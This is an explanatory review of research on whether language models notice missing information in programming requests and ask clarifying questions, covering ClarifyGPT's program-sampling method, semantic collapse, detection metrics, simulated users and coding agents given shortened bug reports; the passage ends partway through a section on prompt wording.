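# Asking clarifying questions before writing code: can language models detect what a request leaves out?

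## What it means for a programming request to lack information

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. A description may ask for a single function, a repair to existing software, or a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of a database. Many descriptions leave out something the result depends on. A human programmer who noticed would usually ask before starting. Language models can ask too, but by default they mostly pick one interpretation and write the code. Research on clarifying questions examines whether a model notices that something is missing, what it asks, and whether the answer leads to a better program.

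*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) includes a small request that lacks information. The request is for a Python function called `incr_list` that takes a list, with the description "Return list with elements incremented by a number." At least two different programs seem to fit that description.

```python
def incr_list(l):
    return [x + 1 for x in l]

def incr_list(l, n):
    return [x + n for x in l]
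```

The version with `n` adds a parameter that the function's original outline lacks. A programmer could defend this addition, since the function has to get the number from somewhere.

The other request asks for the "oldest user" in a database, an example from *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025). "Oldest" could refer to age or to registration date. If a table records both, the queries for the two meanings differ only in the column they sort by.

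```sql
SELECT name FROM users ORDER BY birth_date LIMIT 1;
SELECT name FROM users ORDER BY registration_date LIMIT 1;
```

Both run without an error and return one name, so the person who asked gets no sign that the name may answer a different question.

### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory requests

Wu and colleagues formalize this intuition using sets. Let R be the requirements that a request states, H the set of all programs that satisfy R, and H* the set of programs that the user would accept. A request is ambiguous when some program in H lies outside H*, so a program can do everything the request states and still be wrong. A request is incomplete when adding some missing requirement to R would shrink H to exactly H*. For `incr_list`, the missing requirement might be "by 1". A request is contradictory, or "inconsistent" in their terminology, when H is empty. In their example, the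 description says to add 1, but the sample below it turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5].

Under these definitions, every incomplete request is also ambiguous. Almost every ambiguous request is also incomplete, because a further requirement would settle it. The definitions therefore hardly separate the two, and the difference is one of wording. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the request "Output the square of A + B", which has no missing part but can be read as (A + B)² or as A² + B. The description of `incr_list`, by contrast, omits the number. Strictly speaking, no program satisfies a contradictory request, but a programmer has to drop one of the conflicting requirements, and each choice produces a different program.

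"Underspecified" is a convenient word for a request that omits, is vague about or contradicts something the correct program depends on, so that more than one program could fit. Usage varies, though. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, use the word only for missing information and call multiple readings "semantic ambiguity".

Widely used coding tests give little idea of how often requests lack information because, as *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out, their tasks are concise and well defined. But in a 2024 OpenAI review of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, annotators flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for underspecified problem statements, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). The standard was fairly strict, since the missing information had to be enough to prevent an expert from producing a successful solution.

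Many omissions are harmless. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) distinguishes pragmatic underspecification, where the speaker has a preference and relies on the listener to infer it, from indifferent underspecification, where the speaker would accept any of the results ("use any reasonable color scheme"). A guess can be wrong only in the pragmatic case, but it is hard to tell the two apart from the wording alone.

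Pu and colleagues tested how missing information affects the outcome of a task, using agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. They removed pieces of information from complete tasks and had agents try each shortened version several times. They labelled a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the end results varied, and benign if all attempts reached the same successful end. A fourth label covered deletions that produced a new, valid task. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete request for all users. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. These shares are weak evidence about everyday requests, because the procedure favoured deletions that looked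 important, and the agents rarely finished such office tasks even with full instructions.

### Where the missing fact is

Statisticians have long distinguished epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model does not know, and more data can reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data themselves, and learning cannot remove it. Liu and Erdelt (2026), in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, a study of database questions, place ambiguity overwhelmingly in the aleatoric class, because the input does not contain the answer and only the user can supply it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, think the distinction fits badly once a system can ask questions, because the uncertainty in a vague question is irreducible for a model that can only answer but reducible for one that can ask the user. They propose underspecification uncertainty as a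 separate category.

Someone building a coding assistant has to decide where the model should get a missing fact. Only the user knows what they mean by "oldest", so the model has to ask. The model may not have learned how a particular Python library rounds a number like 2.5, but the user may well not know either, and the answer is in the documentation.

Other missing facts can be found in the code or the data. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a user asks about "New York City" but the table stores "NYC", which a model can discover by checking the column. In another of their examples, a user asks about schools in "Fresno", and the schema (the description of a database's tables, columns and the links between them) has both a city column and a county column. Checking the schema shows the model what to ask, but the user still has to answer. If the database has no relevant column, no reply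 from the user will help. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for bug reports in *Ambig-SWE*. An agent can find out which files need changing, but only the user can describe the behaviour they expected.

A model can also be unsure of its next step, which is easy to confuse with an unclear request. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because hundreds of shirts match, or because the user didn't mention a size. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent give separate scores for its confidence in the next action and for how much the request leaves open. The agent asks a question only when the second score is high.

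### Noticing, asking and using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divide handling an incomplete request into three abilities: detecting that information is missing, asking a well-aimed question to get it, and using the reply. A model can fail at any of them separately. *ClarEval* (2026) describes how three models responded to a request to "organize" a list. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and wrote code that sorted the items by ID in ascending order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and the handling of the ID, and needed three turns to get to the sorting order. GPT-5 Coder immediately asked whether "organize" meant sorting, and in which direction.

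To test only how well models use answers, Fang and colleagues gave them the right questions along with the answers. The models wrote much better code than they did from the ambiguous request, though slightly worse than from a complete description. Most of the loss therefore comes from failing to notice what is missing or to ask about it.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) introduced selective clarification for modern language models in *CLAM*, the idea that a model should ask only when it needs to. They took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous version of each, for instance by replacing a name with a pronoun ("Where in England was she born?"). Their system showed the model a few labelled examples and had it judge whether a new question was ambiguous. If so, a second prompt had the model write a clarifying question, and the model answered the original question after getting a reply. Accuracy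 on the combined set of original and ambiguous questions rose from 34% to 55%, compared with 37.5% when the model was simply told to ask if a question was ambiguous.

The model could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but it almost never asked for clarification when answering one. Kuhn and colleagues guessed that training data contain few dialogues with clarifying questions, but did not pursue the explanation further. The classification test was easy, though, because an unclear "she" is visible in the wording of a question and the labelled examples came from the same data set.

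### Four arrangements for noticing

The trivia result suggests that it matters where in the process the judgement takes place. Researchers have tried four arrangements.

In self-detection, the model that writes the code also decides, while doing the task, whether to ask. This takes the fewest resources, but the extra decision may interfere with the task. Matsnev compared agents that reported a single confidence score, agents that remembered their earlier scores, and agents that also rated the request. Their average task success was 28.6%, 27.8% and 27.0%, respectively. In the failures he inspected, the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on what to do. The tests were mainly shopping and household tasks, with one run per task, so the 1.6-point drop is only weak evidence of interference.

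The same model can make the judgement in a separate call or role, under different instructions. The trivia experiment worked this way, and so does introspection, which means asking the model to list what is unclear in a request before any code exists. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses a team of agents in which one part looks for missing information and another writes the code.

*Curiosity by Design* (2025) presents an assistant in which a classifier, trained only to recognise unclear coding requests, decides whether a second trained model should ask the user a question.

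The remaining arrangement, sampling-based detection, uses a procedure instead of a judgement. It generates several programs from the same request and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the request lacks information. However, Richter and Papadakis (2026) warn in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that the programs may all agree on one reading of an unclear request.

The system in *Ask or Assume?* has several agents, but its abstract names a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that run on the same model share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and differ in their instructions and the text they are given. If such a team does better than a lone agent, the likely reason is that the judging agent has no other task. It probably has no knowledge that the coder lacks, and if the model consistently misinterprets a phrase, both agents may well make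 the same mistake.

### How to score detection

Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 requests, 50 complete and 50 incomplete, and records whether it asks a question about each one. Accuracy is the share of all requests it handles correctly, by asking about the incomplete ones and going ahead with the complete ones. The false positive rate is the share of complete requests it asks about, and the false negative rate is the share of incomplete requests it doesn't ask about. Precision is the share of the requests it asks about that are incomplete, and recall is the share of incomplete requests it asks about. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

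| Behaviour | Asks about incomplete requests | Asks about complete requests | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0% | 100% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Always asks | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Asks selectively | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% | 20% | 40% | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |

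A model that never asks questions scores 50% on accuracy, because half the requests are complete and need no question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues got exactly this result from Qwen 3 Coder, an open-weight model, under three prompts that encouraged questions more and more strongly. If 38% of requests were underspecified, roughly the share in SWE-bench, a model that never asked would score 62%. F1 has a different weakness, since the model that always asks gets the same score as the one that has some ability to tell underspecified requests from complete ones.

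None of these figures accounts for the drawbacks of a needless question. Pu and colleagues list the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the user's loss of trust. Kuhn and colleagues multiplied the score of a correct answer by 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification when the question was already clear, and admitted that the value was arbitrary.

Counting requests also gives credit for useless questions, so other studies count individual questions. Question precision is the share of the model's questions that were needed, and question recall is the share of needed questions that the model asked. Both require a list of the gaps in each request. Liu and Erdelt use a benchmark with 1,550 annotated gaps in 300 database tasks, about five per task. For precision, they also count a question as needed if it concerns a real ambiguity that the annotators did not list.

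Finally, the program itself can be scored by pass@1, the share of tasks on which the first program a model generates passes the tests. For repairs to real software, the usual measure is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the model's change to the code passes the tests.

### Simulated users

Experiments on clarifying questions need someone to answer them. Kuhn and colleagues noted that human participants are expensive and that a later team cannot repeat the same conversations with them, so they had a second language model play the user and gave it the unambiguous version of each question. Most later experiments also simulate the user with a model that is given the full specification and answers from it. In the experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the simulated user may use only what the original bug report states, and otherwise replies that it does not have the information.

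Simulated users vary in how accurately they answer clarifying questions. In the hand-checked sample from Kuhn and colleagues, the simulated user gave the right clarification 98.8% of the time on trivia, but only 67.7% of the time when it had to distinguish two things with the same name. *ClarEval* uses fixed rules to decide whether a question asks about the missing information, and a language model judge agreed with those rules in 193 of 200 cases. In some set-ups, the simulated user dismisses unexpected questions. The one used by Fang and colleagues replies that there is no ambiguity on a point if the question matches none of the annotated ones, even if a reasonable programmer might have asked it.

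The method also determines which requests researchers can study. A simulated user needs a complete version to answer from, so experimenters usually start with a complete request and delete parts of it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues excluded naturally vague bug reports for this reason, and found that those reports contain more code snippets and error messages than the requests they had shortened themselves. They also concede that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Wagner and colleagues describe people who have no conscious preference at first and discover one only through trial and error. A simulated user that has the full specification from the start cannot behave like that.

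## How ClarifyGPT finds gaps by comparing sampled programs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can write a different program each time it gets the same request. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation to detect gaps in a request. It samples several programs and asks the user a question when the programs give different outputs for the same input.

The procedure works only if programs sampled for a clear request behave alike and programs sampled for an unclear request behave differently. Later experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

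### From a request to a question

Mu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a task from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners. The task is to "write a function to sort a list of elements", with no mention of the direction. In simplified form, a model might write either of these programs:

```python
def comb_sort(nums):
    return sorted(nums)

def comb_sort(nums):
    return sorted(nums, reverse=True)
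```

If one program sorts a list in ascending order and another in descending order, the input [3, 1, 2] reveals the difference because they return [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1], but [2, 2] doesn't because both return [2, 2]. Since some inputs miss such differences, ClarifyGPT starts by building a large set of inputs. It prompts the model for a few, including difficult and unusual cases, and then makes many more by randomly changing these according to their type. It might add 1 to a number, repeat an item in a list or delete part of a string. Each changed input joins the set and can be changed again.

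Mu and colleagues split the work this way because a model can follow rules that a random generator would break, such as the rule that every bracket in a string must have a partner. Using the model to write all the inputs would be too slow and expensive. The random changes can still break such a rule. Two correct programs may then behave differently on an input that no user would supply, and the system would ask a needless question.

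Next, the model writes a batch of programs, 25 in the journal version of *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2024). The system runs each program on every input and groups programs with identical outputs. If there is only one group, it returns one of the programs as the answer. Otherwise, it picks one program at random from each group and gives them to the model with the request. The prompt instructs the model to work out how the programs differ and what in the request caused the differences before writing its questions. For the sorting task, the question was "Should the sorting be in ascending or descending order?" The system adds the question and the user's answer to the end of the function's description, and the model writes the final program from that.

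*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) expresses the rule for asking in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely the programs spread over the groups. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. It is zero when all the programs are in one group, and ClarifyGPT asks whenever it is above zero. A single program out of 25 in a different group therefore triggers a question, just as an even split would. The paper's own system, SpecFix, uses the groups and any examples in the request to reword it without asking the user. This raised pass@1 by 33.66% on the requests it changed and by 4.3 percentage points overall.

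ClarifyGPT must be able to generate inputs for the sampled programs and compare their outputs. Mu and colleagues concede that this excludes programs that take images or files, and causes trouble with programs that return nothing, such as code that trains a neural network. They also tried a set of 230 Java tasks from real projects, but had to drop 67 because the functions took project-specific objects as inputs.

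### The original results

Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Both models were superseded long ago, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. In the main test, ten students, researchers and professional developers, each with at least three years of Python experience, answered questions that ClarifyGPT generated with GPT-4. The system flagged 140 of the 427 tasks in a hand-checked part of MBPP as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Pass@1 on all 427 tasks rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. With about 100 tests per task instead of three, it rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

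These gains probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. The participants could see each task's unit tests, including the expected output for every input, and the same kind of test determined whether the final program was correct.

In larger experiments, a language model that could also see the tests replaced the participants. With this simulated user, ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's average pass@1 over five benchmarks from 62.43% to 69.60%. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks about every request, reached 64.17% with the same simulated user, so access to the tests can't explain the whole gain. Much of the gain depended on the three worked examples in ClarifyGPT's prompts. Without them, GPT-4 averaged 63.09%.

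The journal version of *ClarifyGPT* adds a direct test of detection. The ten participants labelled every task in the hand-checked part of MBPP and considered 141 of the 427 ambiguous. Against these labels, the system with GPT-4 had a precision of 88.57% and a recall of 87.94%, with 124 correct detections, 16 false alarms and 17 misses. This is a very good result for a procedure that only compares outputs. However, the participants had also answered the system's questions about some of the tasks, which may have drawn their attention to the gaps it had found. The participants judged a third of the tasks ambiguous, although researchers commonly treat the benchmark's descriptions as clear.

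The sampling makes ClarifyGPT more expensive than having the model answer directly. With ChatGPT, 100 tasks cost about 25 times as much, $0.421 compared with $0.017.

### When every program makes the same mistake

In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption behind the method on three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that can run on consumer hardware. They call it semantic collapse when all the sampled programs behave alike even though the request allows several interpretations. Collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is what the user intended and detrimental if it isn't. The programs alone don't show which kind it is, and ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear in both cases.

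Their main example is MBPP/294, a task from the original benchmark that nobody had altered. It asks for the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, that is, a list that can mix whole numbers, decimals and text. "Maximum" could refer to the largest number of any kind, the largest whole number, or even the last item in alphabetical order. The two numerical readings give these programs:

```python
def max_val(items):
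    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, (int, float)))

def max_val(items):
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, int))
```

For the list ["red", 3, 7.5, 4], the upper program returns 7.5 and the lower one returns 4. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. Because the programs all gave the same results, a system like ClarifyGPT would have returned one of them without asking a question.

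The model's choice was sensible, and many programmers would probably have made it too. A sensible default makes all the programs agree, so the method is weakest when the user wants something slightly unusual. The method also depends heavily on the test inputs. If one of the programs had returned the largest whole number, the system would have detected the difference only if some input contained a decimal larger than every whole number in the list.

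Jia and colleagues had already found a similar case in 2025. A request to delete "repeating" connections from a graph could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or only the extra copies. An example in the request showed that no copy should remain, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept one.

### How often models collapse

To find out how common this is, Richter and Papadakis needed requests with known gaps. For MBPP, they used three altered versions of 378 tasks from *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025). Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each description to make it ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the new descriptions, rated 85% of them as natural and found the intended defect in 93%. The team corrected the failures by hand.

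One original task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version leaves out the word "triangular", and the ambiguous version describes a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". Hardly anyone would ask for a volume in those words, so results on these tasks may not apply to everyday requests.

Richter and Papadakis also used underspecified versions of 164 tasks from HumanEval, another set of short Python functions, and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They had each model write ten programs per request and compared them on the benchmarks' own test inputs.

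On average, the assumption held. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency (the probability that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on a random test input) was 2.79 times as high for the underspecified requests as for the originals. But all ten programs still behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect.

More samples helped some models much more than others. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, going from ten to 25 programs reduced the rate of collapse from 73.0% to 23.8% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 59.8% to 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude solved more of the original tasks than Qwen did, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily show more of its uncertainty in its programs.

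Not all of this collapse led to wrong programs. On the original MBPP descriptions, about one task in ten collapsed onto a wrong program, compared with 23% to 55% of the underspecified ones. Collapse was common on HumanEval too, but most of it was onto correct programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ten programs agreed on 86.6% of the underspecified tasks, and its pass@1 was 87.9%, only five points lower than on the originals. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller losses on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench to example inputs and outputs in the descriptions, which partly make up for the missing words.

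On LiveCodeBench, the models' samples already collapsed onto a wrong program for between 18% and 32% of the original problems, and removing information barely changed the rate. These shared errors probably come from the difficulty of the problems rather than gaps in the requests. They also count against the explanation that the models collapse because they memorised the benchmarks, since the selected problems appeared after the models' training data ends. But memorisation may still contribute to the results on MBPP, where gaps in the request had by far the largest effect.

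A real system would have to generate its own test inputs, as ClarifyGPT does. Richter and Papadakis repeated the comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,000 generated inputs per task. Detrimental collapse became slightly more common on most sets, by a factor of up to 1.14, because the generated inputs distinguished less well between wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, it fell to about half its previous rate. They suggest this is because the generated inputs there matched the model's understanding of the problem more closely.

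### What the questions still achieve

Richter and Papadakis also ran the full procedure with GPT-4.1-mini. Whenever its ten programs fell into more than one group, the model asked a question, a simulated user who knew the intended program answered it, and the process started again with the longer description. The conversation ended once all ten programs agreed.

| Requests | Pass rate without questions | Pass rate with questions | Pass@1 on the original descriptions | Wrong program and no question |
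|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

Asking questions raised the pass rate on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 46.8% after one round and to 51.3% after about four. On HumanEval, it reversed nearly all of the drop in pass rate caused by the missing information. Results were worst on contradictory requests. For almost half of them, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything, and asking about the others raised the pass rate by less than three points. When two statements conflict, a model can follow the same one every time, and then comparing its programs doesn't reveal the conflict.

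Silent failures explain only part of the remaining gap. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, 48.7% of conversations ended with a wrong program. This total includes 23.0% in which the model never asked a question and 25.7% in which it asked at least one. Some of these tasks were too hard for GPT-4.1-mini, which fails about a quarter of the tasks even with the original description. But Richter and Papadakis also point out that the model can ask only about differences between programs it has written. If two wrong programs differ in how they handle an empty list, the model asks about empty lists, and the user never gets a chance to correct the more basic misunderstanding that both programs share.

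Detrimental collapse on these tasks rose from 23.0% before any questions to 37.3% after one round and 48.7% at the end. The pass rate also rose, so the increase in collapse does not mean that the questions made the code worse. The conversation continues until the programs agree, so every task that is still wrong at the end counts as a collapse.

### What ten agreeing programs can prove

Agreement among a few programs is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each time the model writes a program, there is a probability ε that it follows a rival interpretation. The probability that one program misses the rival is 1 − ε, and the probability that k independent programs all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To keep the risk of missing it at or below δ, we need

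(1 − ε)^k ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives k log(1 − ε) ≤ log δ. Since log(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

The smallest sufficient number of samples is this value rounded up to a whole number. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) gave this bound for disagreement between programs, and Richter and Papadakis applied it to semantic collapse.

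For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Solving for ε gives 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is about 0.26 when k is 10. So ten agreeing programs rule out only rival interpretations that would appear in more than about 26% of the model's programs. An interpretation that appears in 20% of them could still be missed. Ruling out rivals that appear more than 1% of the time would take about 300 programs.

| Programs per task | Rival interpretations ruled out at 95% confidence | Cost of 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
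|---|---|---|
| 5 | above about 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | above about 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | above about 11% | $32.60 |
| 300 | above about 1% | over $391 |

Generating one program per task costs about $1.30 for the whole set. Generating 300 per task costs just over a dollar for each short function, before the user has answered any questions. A system can save some of this money by stopping as soon as two programs disagree, but it has to generate all 300 when they keep agreeing, as they do for every clear request that the model handles well. Richter and Papadakis note that researchers have been using fewer samples as models have become more expensive, which makes rarer interpretations harder to catch.

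Increasing the number of programs from ten to 25 helped only a little in their tests. With GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks fell from 11.1% to 8.5%, at 2.5 times the cost. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, costs nothing extra, and the rate fell from 15.1% at a temperature of 0.2 to 10.3% at 1.0. However, very high temperatures tend to make the code worse, which limits how far the temperature can be raised.

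The bound also measures only how likely the model is to write a different program, whereas the user needs to know whether the request allows one. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 never interprets MBPP/294 as a request for the largest whole number, 3,000 programs will agree just as ten did. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Richter and Papadakis spread their requests over different sessions and access keys in case the companies that run the models were reusing stored replies.

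### Disagreement can also be a bug

The opposite error, asking about a clear request, follows from an inequality that Valentin and colleagues proved. Suppose the intended function has exactly one correct output for each input. Let E be the probability that a randomly chosen program is wrong on a random input, and I the probability that two independently written programs give different outputs on it. Their outputs can differ only if at least one program is wrong, which has probability at most E + E, so I ≤ 2E.

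Disagreement between the programs therefore proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, but doesn't show why. The programs may implement different interpretations of the request, or one may contain an ordinary bug. ClarifyGPT's rule treats both cases as ambiguity, so if 24 programs are correct and one stops a loop too early, the user still has to answer a question about the request.

Disagreement between sampled programs works well as a warning that the code may be wrong. Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval and found disagreement on about two-thirds of the tasks where a model made errors, with no false alarms. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised that share by eight percentage points. On the remaining third, the programs agreed but were wrong, even though the models were given the original, supposedly clear task descriptions.

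The guarantee against false alarms holds only when there is one correct output. Someone who asks for the distinct items in a list may not care about their order, in which case two programs can return the items in different orders and both be acceptable. A system that compares outputs exactly would ask this person which order they prefer.

### A second measurement with milder ambiguity

*Clarity Is Not Assumed*, from April 2026, provides independent data on both kinds of error. It introduces Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 Python tasks from HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a larger collection with more complex instructions. Each task has four reworded versions with different kinds of ambiguity:

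- Lexical ambiguity comes from a single word. A "pattern" in a string may be a literal piece of text or a regular expression, a formula that matches many texts.
- Syntactic ambiguity comes from the grammar. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" may refer to the sorted list or to the original.
- Semantic ambiguity comes from a whole phrase. To "remove duplicate occurrences" may mean to keep one copy of each repeated number or none.
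- Vagueness comes from a missing detail, as in a request for "the product of the digits" when the function should multiply only the odd ones.

Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 wrote and screened the new versions. The researchers then checked all 1,312 versions of 328 tasks by hand, which took more than 246 hours of work. They did not check the other 3,904 versions. To pass, a version had to keep the original meaning as one plausible reading and allow at least one other that leads to different behaviour.

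Six models released between 2023 and January 2025 wrote five programs for each request. Pass@1 fell by an average of 7.22 percentage points, but GPT-4 accounts for about half of the total loss. It lost 27 to 32 points on every kind of ambiguity in the BigCodeBench tasks, where no other model lost much more than ten. Such a large and even drop may have a cause other than ambiguity, perhaps the format of GPT-4's replies. The other five models lost only about 4.2 points on average over the whole benchmark. Larbi and colleagues measured losses of 20 to 40 points with their rewritten requests. The loss evidently depends a great deal on how the experimenters remove information from the requests.

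The researchers measured disagreement with a conflict rate, the share of pairs among the five programs in which one program passes a test that the other fails. On the HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised this rate from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3. This agrees with Richter and Papadakis's finding that unclear requests produce more disagreement on average, and confirms that clear requests also produce a fair amount. On the BigCodeBench tasks that the researchers checked by hand, the models' conflict rates for the original descriptions ranged from 12.68% to 50.12%, and the rate for CodeLlama, the weakest model, was slightly higher on the clear requests than on the ambiguous ones.

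A short calculation shows that these models often collapsed too. Five programs form ten pairs, and if even one program differs from the rest, at least four pairs conflict. Any request with some disagreement therefore has a conflict rate of at least 40%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 17.45%, so its five programs must have had identical test results on at least 56% of the ambiguous HumanEval requests. For GPT-4, the figure is at least 29%. These figures include cases where the shared reading was correct, and they count programs as alike if they fail the same tests in different ways, so they are only a rough check on the rates that Richter and Papadakis found.

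The researchers recommend treating disagreement between programs as a warning sign of ambiguity, and their results suggest a reason to prefer this to asking the model whether a request is ambiguous. They asked five of the models that question directly, without having them write any code. For most of them, precision was close to 50%, which is what a model would score by calling every request ambiguous when half of them are. Claude 3.5 nearly did this. It flagged at least 93.9% of the ambiguous requests of every kind and nearly as many of the clear ones. GPT-4 was sometimes a little better at telling them apart. On the HumanEval tasks with lexical ambiguity, it flagged 79% of the ambiguous requests and about 64% of the originals, a figure calculated from its precision.

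Larbi and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had models sort clear descriptions from unclear ones. The models' answers correlated with the correct labels at between −0.1 and 0.55, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the apparent false alarms in both experiments may be justified, though, because participants in the ClarifyGPT study considered a third of their MBPP tasks ambiguous as originally worded.

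Even when a model was right that a request was ambiguous, it often couldn't identify the cause. Claude 3.5 reported an ambiguity without correctly identifying its source on 73.2% of the BigCodeBench requests with syntactic ambiguity in the hand-checked set. It offered plausible interpretations or options for the user to choose from on only 17.1%.

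## Whether coding agents notice that a bug report is incomplete

Unlike a model writing a short function, an agent that repairs a real program can read the existing code, run it and try to reproduce the error before it decides whether to ask anyone. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether such agents notice an incomplete bug report, using four models in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) and adding two more in *Ambig-SWE*, the version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the differences between conditions matter more than the scores.

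### Shortened issues and a simulated user

The experiment starts from SWE-bench Verified, 500 GitHub issues that remained after reviewers removed those with unclear descriptions or faulty tests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues treated these issues as complete. They told GPT-4o to summarise each one so abstractly that a coding agent would understand the general problem but couldn't solve it. On average, a summary keeps about 18% of the words in the original issue and 8.5% of its names and other specific entities.

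One summary, for instance, reports that a method fails on byte input in Python 3, although a similar method accepts both text and bytes. The summary omits the method's name, `Header.fromstring`, which appears in the full issue.

The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework that lets a model edit files and run commands. There were three settings:

- In the full setting, the agent gets the complete issue along with the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
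- In the hidden setting, it gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
- In the interaction setting, it gets the summary and can question a simulated user. The user is GPT-4o, which has the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files that need changing.

### Three prompts, from neutral to insistent

To measure detection, the researchers gave each agent either the full or the shortened version of an issue and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns, repeating the test with three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask about anything unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate prompt told it to check carefully for missing details before attempting a solution, and to skip questions only if it was absolutely sure it had everything. The strong prompt warned that success depended on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities could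 affect the outcome. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

The table shows two error rates for five of the models. The false positive rate comes first, followed by the false negative rate.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
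| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4, did best. It handled 89% of the issues correctly under the strong prompt, but under the neutral prompt it failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues.

Under the moderate and strong prompts, Llama 3.1 asked questions about most issues, whether or not they were complete. Its false negative rate was only 6%, but it also asked questions about 93% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often under the strong prompt, the opposite of what the researchers intended. It asked questions about 69% of the shortened issues under the neutral prompt and only 6% under the strong one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it.

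### What it means that wording moves the figures

A model's error rates depend on how well it can tell the two kinds of issue apart, and also on how readily it asks. To separate the two, subtract the share of complete issues it asks about from the share of shortened issues it asks about. A model that asks at random scores zero on this measure, however often it asks. In terms of the error rates, the difference is

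1 − false negative rate − false positive rate.

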